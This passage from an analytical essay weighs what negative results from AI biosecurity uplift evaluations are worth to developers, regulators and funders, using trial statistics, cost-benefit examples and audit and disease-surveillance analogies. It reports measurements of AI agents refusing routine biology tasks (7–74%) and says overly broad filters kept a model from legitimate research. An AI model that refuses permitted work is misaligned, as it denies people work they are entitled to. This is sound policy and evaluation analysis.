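Hong and colleagues gave the main result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. After seeing how few people had finished the core sequence, they also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that AI has related effects on different tasks, and that a person who is good at one task tends to be good at the others. This lets the results of the easier tasks inform the estimates for the harder ones.

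| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, difference in success rates | −1.4 points | −8.8 to +6.1 points |
| Core sequence, risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, risk ratio from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, risk ratio from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row comes from a normal approximation applied to the four and five successes. The other three are the trial's published figures.

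The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the second row, it applies to the effect on completing all three core tasks, and in the last row, to the effect on one similar task that the trial did not include. The two limits are not interchangeable, because small gains on several tasks can multiply. If AI made success on each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make completing all three almost 2.9 times as likely.

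A release committee could read the main result in three ways.

**"There was no significant difference."** This is true, but a committee in a hurry may take it to mean that the models don't help and decide that it can do without safeguards. The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

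The result is still some evidence against a doubling of the success rate. The data are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the rate, when each possibility is given the baseline success rate that fits the data best. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 28%. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, since the data are about seven times as probable if AI made no difference as if it tripled the rate.

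**"A rise of more than about 6 points is unlikely."** A committee can compare this limit with a threshold. If a developer had said beforehand that it would act on a 10-point rise, the trial would support a negative finding for people and tasks like these. If its threshold had been 3 points, the trial would be inconclusive. The 6-point limit comes from a normal approximation, and a method better suited to small numbers puts it nearer 7 points. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the normal approximation's limit to 9 points.

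**"A 2.6-fold effect is not excluded."** A committee that reads this will probably keep its safeguards. If the danger is proportional to the number of people who can do the work, a model that multiplies that number by 2.6 is serious, even if few people are involved.

The second and third readings are compatible, though they sound contradictory. A 2.6-fold effect fits the data best if about 3% of novices would succeed without AI and 8% with it. That is a rise of only about 5 percentage points, which is within both limits.

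Which reading is more useful depends on how often real attackers would succeed without AI. Suppose only one would-be attacker in 1,000 could do the work unaided. A limit of 6 points would then allow 60 more successes per 1,000 people, which is not reassuring. A 2.6-fold limit would allow fewer than two more, but this assumes that AI has the same proportional effect on a much harder task, which the trial can't show. It seems best to publish both limits and the numbers of successes behind them.

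### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the low success rates was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits that explanation. If it is right, the result should hold for some time, because a better chatbot would still not give people hands-on practice.

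Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and decide on a method. They could do both at a computer, so a good model ought to have helped. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice. Only 12 of them finished the task, which seemed to show that the difficulty was in the physical lab work.

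The reanalysis, by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on work was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

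The conversations showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope better with badly written questions. A rough calculation shows how much correcting one error could change the result. If all 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then finished, about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

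This is a specific reason to think that the trial's estimate is too low for current models. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large effect on the whole core sequence, because more than four-fifths of the AI group also failed to produce the virus, and better advice on DNA assembly would not have fixed that.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, doubt that a lack of practical skill offers lasting protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity experts may rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or an AI model, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the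 three core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle over eight weeks.

### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large effect in the same month that Hong and colleagues published their null result. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

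The critique *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a ratio of about 3.4, so the headline figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds. The novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Forty-seven people did the programming tasks, usually one each, but a separate group of only ten did all the written and multiple-choice work, so the written answers were far from independent.

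Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result is good evidence that, on written questions, AI can make up for a lack of training. It doesn't show that a novice with AI knows more than an expert with AI.

The two studies may have reached different results because of how people asked the AI for help. Specialists write benchmark questions carefully and include the relevant details, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial had to work out what to ask and then judge whether the answer was right. It would be too simple to say that AI helps people at a desk but not at a laboratory bench, because the reanalysis of the DNA assembly task found that many people in the trial went wrong at a step they could have done at a desk.

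Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same difficulty. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not drawing on everything the models could do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph would have been an easy way to ask what had gone wrong. However, heavy users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

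More computing power won't solve this elicitation problem. A trial with people measures the model and its users together, and users get better with practice. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the $1.9 million laboratory trial, wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that other companies might also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts soon after a model's release would miss both improvements.

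### Were novices the right people to test?

Some critics say the trial tested the wrong people. They argue that a better model helps experts first, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If so, by the time a trial shows uplift in novices, people with some training will have been benefiting for a long time. The critics also point to past attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and the person who probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a senior government scientist.

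The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 on average among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. For AI to add as much danger through experts as through novices, it would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's. That is possible only if novices gain almost nothing, as when every novice fails with or without AI. If AI raised a novice's chance by even a tenth of a percentage point, an expert's would have to rise by 150 points, which is impossible.

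The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to kill. It also ignores people between novices and experts, such as biology graduates who lack one or two skills. There are far more of them than people with doctorates, and they need much less help than novices. If the critics are right that AI is best at filling specific gaps in knowledge, this may be the most important group to test.

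There is little evidence about who gains most from AI. Marcus pointed to the biologists in OpenAI's study, whose accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. But OpenAI had given only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the difference may reflect the model's refusals as well as the biologists' training. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about experts.

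Righetti accepts that the trial covered only one kind of threat, and wants researchers to pilot studies of experts now. These studies are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so two small groups may be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, and compare each expert's results under the two conditions. Zhang and colleagues used this design with their ten novices.

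The choice of participants also determines which threshold a result can inform. Active Site's trial is relevant to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training, but it can't support a claim that a model is below CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. Anthropic's closest decisions are now about CB-2, which concerns people the trial didn't study.

### The narrowest claim

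Batalis suggests asking what the researchers measured in any evaluation and which claims that supports. Active Site measured how often novices completed three separate tasks, with the laboratory and materials provided. Someone working in secret would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into a single project, which would make success less likely. Someone with more than the trial's eight weeks, or a friend to ask, would have a better chance. So the trial's success rates could be higher or lower than those in a real attempt.

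The narrowest claim the trial supports is about its participants and people like them. When novices worked alone for eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, adding mid-2025 AI models to the internet probably did not raise the share who completed all three core tasks by more than about 6 or 7 percentage points.

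## What a negative finding is worth to a decision maker

Whether the Active Site trial was worth running depends on what a decision maker would do differently after learning its result. Economists measure this with the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. If no possible result would change the decision, the value is zero, even if the trial was done carefully.

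### One decision, worked through

Suppose a release committee is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model. Releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $1 billion in harm. The safeguards cost $50 million and prevent all of that harm. The committee can first run a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Suppose the committee initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of $100 million, so if there is no test, the committee pays $50 million for safeguards.

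Suppose the committee tests 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the committee adds safeguards, as it would have done without the test. The test does not flag the other ten dangerous models or the other 810 harmless ones, so an unflagged model has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Its expected harm is about $12 million, and the committee can release it without safeguards.

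On average, the committee now spends $9 million on safeguards (18% of $50 million) and suffers $10 million of harm (1% of $1 billion). Its expected cost has fallen from $50 million to $19 million, so the test is worth $31 million, all of which comes from the clean results.

A committee that starts with a 2% suspicion is in the opposite position. Its expected harm is $20 million, less than the price of the safeguards, so without a test it releases the model unguarded. A clean result doesn't change that decision. An alarm raises the committee's estimate of the chance of danger to about 16%, and it then adds safeguards. The test is worth about $12 million, all of it from the alarms. But 88% of the time the result will be clean and the committee will release the model unguarded, as planned. A funder who looked back at one of those tests would see money spent with no visible effect, even though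 the test was worth buying.

| Suspicion before the test | Decision without a test | After a clean result | After an alarm | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | Release | Release | $0 | $5m |
| 2% | Release | Release | Safeguards | $12m | $19m |
| 5% | Either | Release | Safeguards | $38m | $48m |
| 10% | Safeguards | Release | Safeguards | $31m | $45m |
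| 20% | Safeguards | Release | Safeguards | $17m | $40m |
| 40% | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | $0 | $30m |

The test is worth most to a committee that is undecided. If the committee's suspicion is below about 0.6% or above about 32%, no result from this test would change its decision.

The last column, which gives the value of perfect information, calls for caution. At a suspicion of 40%, a perfect test would be worth $30 million, but the real test would be worth nothing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI projects to try out, treats the value of perfect information as only an upper bound and requires users to estimate what their proposed experiment could teach them as well.

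The two committees also need different kinds of accuracy. For the committee that starts at a 10% chance of danger, each percentage point of sensitivity is worth about $0.95 million and each point of specificity about $0.45 million. If sensitivity falls below about 57%, the chance of danger after a clean result stays above 5%, so the committee keeps its safeguards whatever the result and the negative finding is worth nothing. For the committee that starts at 2%, a point of specificity is worth $0.49 million and a point of sensitivity only $0.19 million. This committee mainly needs to know that an alarm is real, and the test is worth nothing to it once specificity falls below about 65%.

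These sums count the full $1 billion of harm, whoever suffers it. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers. At a suspicion of 10%, the developer's own expected loss from releasing without safeguards is $10 million, so it releases. Even after an alarm, its expected loss is only $50 million, equal to the price of the safeguards, so it has no financial reason to run the test. A regulator who counts everyone's losses, and who would otherwise require the safeguards, should value the test at $31 million.

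### How strong a clean result has to be

Kaur's rule for choosing a standard of evidence, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes from the same comparison of costs. Call the cost of releasing a dangerous model C1 and the cost of an unnecessary delay C2. The decision maker should release when

P(dangerous, given the result) × C1 ≤ P(acceptable, given the result) × C2

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by C1 leaves the odds of danger on the left and C2/C1 on the right. If L is the loss ratio C1/C2, the odds of danger after the test must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so

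likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × odds before the test)

A clean result must therefore divide the odds of danger by at least L times the odds before the test.

In the example, releasing a dangerous model costs $950 million more than guarding it, and unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million, so L is 19. A 10% suspicion that the model is dangerous means odds of 1 to 9. To justify release, a clean result has to divide those odds by at least 19/9, or about 2.1. The committee's test divides them by nine. With a sensitivity of 57%, it would divide them by only about 2.1. Below that sensitivity, a clean result would not justify release, so the test would have no value to the committee.

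| Loss ratio | Suspicion 2% | Suspicion 10% | Suspicion 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | No evidence needed | 2.1 | 19 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 204 | 1,111 | 10,000 |

Each cell gives the factor by which a clean result must divide the odds of danger. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. This regulator needs a hundredfold reduction in the odds, the most demanding of the claims for which Kaur worked out sample sizes.

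People who agree about the losses at stake can still demand very different evidence. A developer with a 2% suspicion of danger and a critic with a 50% suspicion might both accept a loss ratio of 100. The developer will then be satisfied by a result that halves the odds of danger, while the critic will want one that cuts them by a factor of 100. Arguing about the quality of the test won't settle this, because they disagree about how likely the danger was before anyone ran it. Kaur wants evaluators to publish the loss ratio and the starting odds next to each result, and disagreements like this seem a good reason to do so.

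### What one null result did to expert opinion

The arithmetic describes how people should change their minds, and researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute measured how much they did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before they could see the results of the Active Site trial. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the trial's outcome and estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the true results and answered again.

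The results surprised most of the forecasters. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' medians were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' were 8% and 16%. Groups this small allow only a rough comparison, but it should concern a committee that relies on specialists' opinions instead of a trial.

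Among the 65 people who answered twice, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people (40%) lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their predictions down slightly. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best responded much like the rest. Six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs.

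If the two medians were one person's estimates, the trial would have divided that person's estimated odds of an outbreak by about 1.5. This is a small change after such a surprising result, but a sensible one, because the question also covered laboratory accidents, attackers who are not novices, and attackers who don't use AI. Even proof that chatbots are useless to beginners would not change those risks.

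The forecasters also disagreed less the second time. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the results.

A worse result would have changed the forecasters' estimates more. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% in that scenario, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. But the forecasters didn't expect results like these. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

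If they are right, another trial will probably produce another null result and change few minds. Its value would then come mostly from the chance that they are wrong, as in the example of the committee with a 2% suspicion. That chance is not small, because the same people had just misjudged the first trial, and Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

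The trial changed what people believed, which is worth money only if somebody then drops a precaution that costs more than it saves, or moves the effort to a more serious threat. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated chance of $1 trillion of damage comes to $1 billion, but valuing the change in belief at that amount would be too high, because the trial did not make an outbreak any less likely.

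### Precautions for want of a negative finding

A negative finding is most useful in practice where the rules put the burden of proof on the developer. In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model above a threshold, and for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Like the committee that starts at 10%, a developer under such a rule pays for safeguards unless a test gives it enough reason not to.

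In May 2025, Anthropic applied a higher safety standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had come out below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did so much better on the key tests that Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for the higher standard, though it had not established that the model required it.

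OpenAI made the same kind of decision three times in the following nine months. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm, but treated it as High risk. In August it did the same for GPT-5. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because, according to the model's system card, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such precautions, by several developers, among the main events of the year it covers.

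When people repeat an unresolved doubt, they soon start treating it as settled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, although the system card had not found that the model reached that level.

The precautions have drawbacks, which the companies have mostly described rather than quantified. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. It expected them to add "moderate" computing costs and block some legitimate questions. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted it.

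One harm of lacking a negative finding is that models refuse harmless work, and researchers have measured how often such refusals occur. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published biology papers and 46 fictional projects that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Some of these refusals would remain even if every model had a sound negative finding, so the figures don't measure the harm caused by lacking one.

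Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case of safeguards restricting legitimate use, but there the tests had found a danger. Anthropic's assessments indicated that the model could give an attacker significant uplift, and the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the company loosened the filters in August, the model still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker one, so professional biologists could not use it for research. A developer that takes the same measures only because it can't rule out a danger may keep researchers from using its model without making anyone safer.

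Better tests might not have saved all this money, because a more sensitive test of Opus 4 or GPT-5.3-Codex might have found the danger. Any saving would also have been brief. OpenAI now classifies two later cybersecurity models as High and Critical outright, and Anthropic argued that adding the protections to Opus 4 early let it refine them before it needed them.

The value of a test depends on how much spending a clean result can avoid. Suppose half of the $50 million in the example is spent developing safeguards that the next model will need anyway. A clean result can then save only the other $25 million. For the committee that starts at 10%, the value of the test falls from $31 million to $10.5 million. Halving the avoidable cost removes two-thirds of the value because the risk of missing a danger stays the same.

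### Do outsiders pay for a clean result?

If customers, insurers or lenders rewarded developers for credible negative findings, developers would have a reason to pay for them. There is little evidence on whether this happens in AI. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because auditors usually report that nothing is materially wrong. It also has a longer record, and researchers can check whether lenders charge audited companies less.

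In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2011) studied private American companies, most of which can choose whether to have an audit. About three-quarters were unaudited. The audited companies paid interest rates 0.69 percentage points lower, or $6,900 a year less on a $1 million loan. Lenders also gave more weight to audited accounts, and had some reason to, because profits in those accounts better predicted the next year's cash flow.

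Ichev, Koren and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*. They followed 7,420 small private firms between 2006 and 2022, none of which were required to have an audit. The firms that chose to have one paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher than those that didn't, whether or not the auditor was one of the four largest accounting firms. The audited firms' earnings were also less informative about future performance.

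Self-selection could produce either result, whatever effect audits have on interest rates. A safe company may buy an audit to show that it has nothing to hide, though it would have borrowed cheaply anyway. A risky company may buy one because no bank will lend to it otherwise. Suppose that an audit cuts any company's interest rate by half a point, and that without one, safe companies pay 5% and risky ones 8%. If 80% of audited companies and 30% of unaudited ones are risky, the audited companies will pay 6.9% on average and the unaudited ones 5.9%. Audits would appear to raise rates by a full point, even though they lowered each audited company's rate by half a point.

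Ichev and colleagues interpret their result to mean that risky firms use audits to get loans they could not otherwise have had, and that the high rate reflects the risk.

Minnis tried to remove the problem statistically, using differences in how common audits are across American states. If state rules on accountants cause these differences, they can serve as a rough substitute for assigning audits at random. Cassar (2011) doubted this approach in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*. The share of audited firms ranged from 8.1% to 38.5% across states, and colleagues at the conference where Minnis presented the work doubted that accounting rules could explain such a wide gap. The gap might instead reflect local wealth or industry, which also affect interest rates. Minnis's data also lacked the terms of the loans. In a separate national survey, Cassar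 found no significant link between audits and interest rates after allowing for firm size.

Other studies have mostly supported Minnis. Huq, Hartwig and Rudholm (2022), in *Do audited firms have a lower cost of debt?*, also used a method designed to deal with self-selection and estimated a saving of 0.47 points. Of the seven earlier studies they summarise, five found that audits lowered the cost of borrowing, one that they raised it and one no significant link. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) describes a neater approach. An American regulator inspects foreign auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States, and the clients do not choose the timing. The study used these inspections to examine what happens when a company's accounts become more credible.

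On balance, lenders probably do charge audited companies less interest, by about half a percentage point. That discount is for the checking itself rather than for a clean verdict. HKUST (2018) describes a study of how the verdict affects loans. After a company's auditors added a warning or reservation to their report, lenders charged the company an average of 17 basis points more, though some of that increase may reflect bad news the lenders already had from elsewhere.

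An AI developer that invites outside evaluators may be confident in its model, or it may be responding to customers who are already worried. Comparing its sales with those of a developer that refuses would therefore reveal little about what the evaluation was worth. A law that required evaluations of some models but not others would provide much better evidence.

Outsiders' willingness to pay is also a poor guide to when checking is needed. During the American housing boom before 2008, banks cut back on collecting clean audited accounts from construction firms nearly twice as fast as from other firms, according to *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*. The cuts were deepest where construction was growing fastest. Banks that collected more audited accounts in the boom had smaller loan losses in the crash. Buyers of AI may also lose interest in verification during a boom, just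 as it becomes most useful to them.

### Value beyond the immediate decision

A test that changes no decision today can still be worth running. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* advises against an experiment whose information is worth less than the experiment costs, unless the company names an independent reason to run it. This requirement is useful because "we will learn a lot" could justify any test.

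A negative finding can give decision makers a baseline. Far fewer of Active Site's novices succeeded without AI than the researchers had planned for, so anyone who designs a similar trial can now choose a realistic sample size. The baseline will also stay useful longer than the comparison with AI, because a new model doesn't change what novices can do with the internet alone, though improvements to the internet can.

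Negative findings can also help outsiders trust an evaluator's warnings. Outsiders who have seen only its alarms can't tell whether it would raise one over any model. A published record of negative findings that later held up helps rule this out, which makes the evaluator's next warning more valuable.

### When nobody can price the harm

Many people will object that the $1 billion in the example is invented, and that nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a pandemic or a power grid collapse. If that estimate is a guess, the value of the test seems to be a guess too, because it is calculated from the estimate.

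Part of the answer is that the harm figure does less work than it seems to. A committee that starts at 10% would change its decision after one result or the other for any harm between $100 million and $4.1 billion. It needs to know only that the true figure lies somewhere in that range. And however large the harm, the test can never be worth more than the $50 million that the safeguards cost, because avoiding an unnecessary precaution is the most that a clean result can save. Companies can estimate the cost of safeguards far better than the cost of a catastrophe. (If no safeguard works, the precaution is to withhold the model, and the limit is whatever its release would have been worth.)

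The larger the possible harm, the more sensitive the test must be. If the harm were $10 billion, a clean result from the 90% test would no longer justify dropping the safeguards, and the committee would need a sensitivity of about 96%. At $100 billion it would need 99.6%. A mediocre test is therefore worth nothing to a decision maker who is already taking precautions against an enormous harm, because even a clean result would not justify dropping those precautions.

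In prompt testing, misjudging the size of a harm matters less than misjudging its frequency. Under Kaur's rule, when the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds about 460 to the number of clean prompts required. Making the harmful output ten times as rare multiplies the required number by ten.

Some researchers estimate probabilities without putting a price on outcomes. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how likely a set of tests is to detect each level of danger and deliberately leaves out the harm that would follow. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability of kinds of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Developers can check the bound as often as they like and stop testing when it falls below a chosen threshold.

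Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and that choice implies a judgment about how much worse a dangerous release would be than an unnecessary precaution. A committee that starts with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, and drops its safeguards after a negative result that divides the odds by nine, is acting as if a dangerous release were at most 81 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. If its members think the ratio is higher, they should ask for a better test.

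The objection is stronger against the probability than against the price. Before seeing the trial's results, the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. In the example, the 90% test changes decisions only for suspicions between 0.6% and 32%, a range of about 55-fold. If experts disagreed as widely about a single model, some would rightly consider the test worthless and others would rightly want to buy it. A committee can't use the calculation to decide which experts to believe, but it can use it to work out how confident it would have to be before the test stopped affecting its decision.

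## How to budget for tests that usually find nothing

A funder who paid for a good test and got a clean result has to decide how much to spend next year. An evaluation team that found nothing has few results to show, so its budget is easy to cut. After a cut, the team will probably be less able to find problems, whether or not the danger has gone.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous capability and the team's tests detect 90% of them. The team finds nine and misses one. If a budget cut halves the tests' sensitivity, the team finds four or five and misses five or six. A funder who judges the danger by the number of findings would think it had halved, and might cut the budget again.

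### What France pays to look for a disease it doesn't have

Since 2005, France has been officially free of bovine brucellosis, an infection that makes cows abort and can spread to people. About 35% of herds had it when surveillance began in 1965. Hénaux and Calavas (2017), in *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country*, estimated that France was still spending €14.9 million a year looking for it. France had some reason to keep looking, because in 2012 one herd caught the infection from a cow bought in Belgium, which was also officially free, and another caught it from wild ibex. Two people who ate raw-milk cheese became infected in the second outbreak.

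Surveillance cost €14.9 million a year, so each of the two outbreaks in 2012 cost about €7.5 million to find. In a year without an outbreak, the cost per case is infinite. A minister could not use either figure to judge whether the surveillance was any good.

Hénaux and Calavas instead calculated how much system sensitivity the money bought, meaning the chance of detecting the disease within a year if 0.01% of herds, or about 20, had it. French surveillance had three parts. Requiring farmers to report every abortion cost €2.9 million and had a sensitivity of 60%. Testing every herd annually cost €8.6 million, with a sensitivity of 76%, and checking some newly bought cattle cost €3.4 million, with a sensitivity of 17%.

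If the three parts miss infections independently, the chance that all of them miss is 0.40 × 0.24 × 0.83, or about 8%, so the system should detect the disease 92% of the time. The researchers' simulations gave slightly less, 91%, probably because a herd with only one infected animal is hard to find both by blood tests and by waiting for abortions.

They then priced 19 other designs, including these:

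| Design | Cost per year | Sensitivity at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | €14.9m | 91% |
| Current system without checks on bought cattle | €11.5m | 89% |
| Report every abortion, test a random 20% of herds | €8.2m | 84% |
| Report every abortion, test 20% of herds, all frequent buyers | €8.1m | 97% |
| Report only repeated abortions, test the same frequent buyers | €5.8m | 95% |
| As above, but test only a fifth of the animals in each beef herd | €2.3m | 73% |

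The checks on bought cattle cost €3.4 million and added less than two percentage points to sensitivity. Testing frequent buyers instead of random herds added 13 points at almost no cost, because frequent buyers in the model are 15 times as likely to bring in the infection as herds that buy nothing. The designs that kept sensitivity at about 90% or more cost between 20% and 61% less than the current system.

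A ministry that bought surveillance this way would choose the level of infection it wanted to detect and the sensitivity it required, then look for the cheapest design that met both requirements. The price would depend heavily on the level chosen, but not on how many cases turned up. For example, the last design in the table has a sensitivity of about 90% if the ministry only needs to detect infection once it reaches 0.02% of herds.

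The savings may be smaller than they look. About 30% of the vets' fees also pay for work on other diseases, so farmers would still pay some of that money. Similarly, an AI evaluator may use the same software and staff to test for several dangers, so dropping one test would not save its full listed price.

The targeted designs also assume that infection arrives through trade, but the ibex outbreak did not start that way. Hénaux and Calavas considered the risk from wildlife negligible after a large cull, and suggested adding the 76 farms that share pasture with ibex to the high-risk group. An evaluator who spends the whole budget on the most likely threats runs the same risk of missing an unlikely one, so it seems sensible to keep part of the budget for those.

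### What AI tests cost

Published costs for AI evaluations are rare, but Righetti's essay for METR gives three from biology. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million to build, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, cost $2.9 million.

A benchmark should cost much less per result than a trial because evaluators can rerun it on every new model. But Righetti points out that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. If LAB-Bench could help rule out danger for only six months, replacing it that often would cost $5.8 million a year, while two trials a year would cost $3.8 million.

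Most of a trial's cost is fixed, because researchers have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and equip a laboratory however many people take part. If, say, $1.5 million of the $1.9 million was fixed, a trial with twice as many participants would have cost $2.3 million, while two separate trials of the original size would have cost $3.8 million. Doubling the number of participants would also have reduced the margin of error by about 30%.

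Righetti also says that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial. A developer who wants to measure the effect of one particular model needs a separate group of participants for it, which is much more expensive.

### A trial every six months

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so developers could hardly run such a trial before every release. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, each covering several models. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still informative.

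Suppose a trial finds little uplift from models that score up to 60% on a benchmark. A committee could then assume that this result probably applies to a new model that scores 55%. If a new model scores 80%, which is outside the tested range, the committee would need other evidence until the next trial.

The proposal works only if a developer can undo a release decision, which it can't do after publishing the weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a later trial finds uplift, though people will have had some months to misuse the model. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is unacceptable.

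### Choosing a second test

Suppose a benchmark costs $0.4 million and detects a dangerous capability 60% of the time, while a trial costs $2 million and detects it 70% of the time. The prices are realistic, but the detection rates are invented. The benchmark provides 150 percentage points of detection per $1 million and the trial provides 35, so a funder would start with the benchmark.

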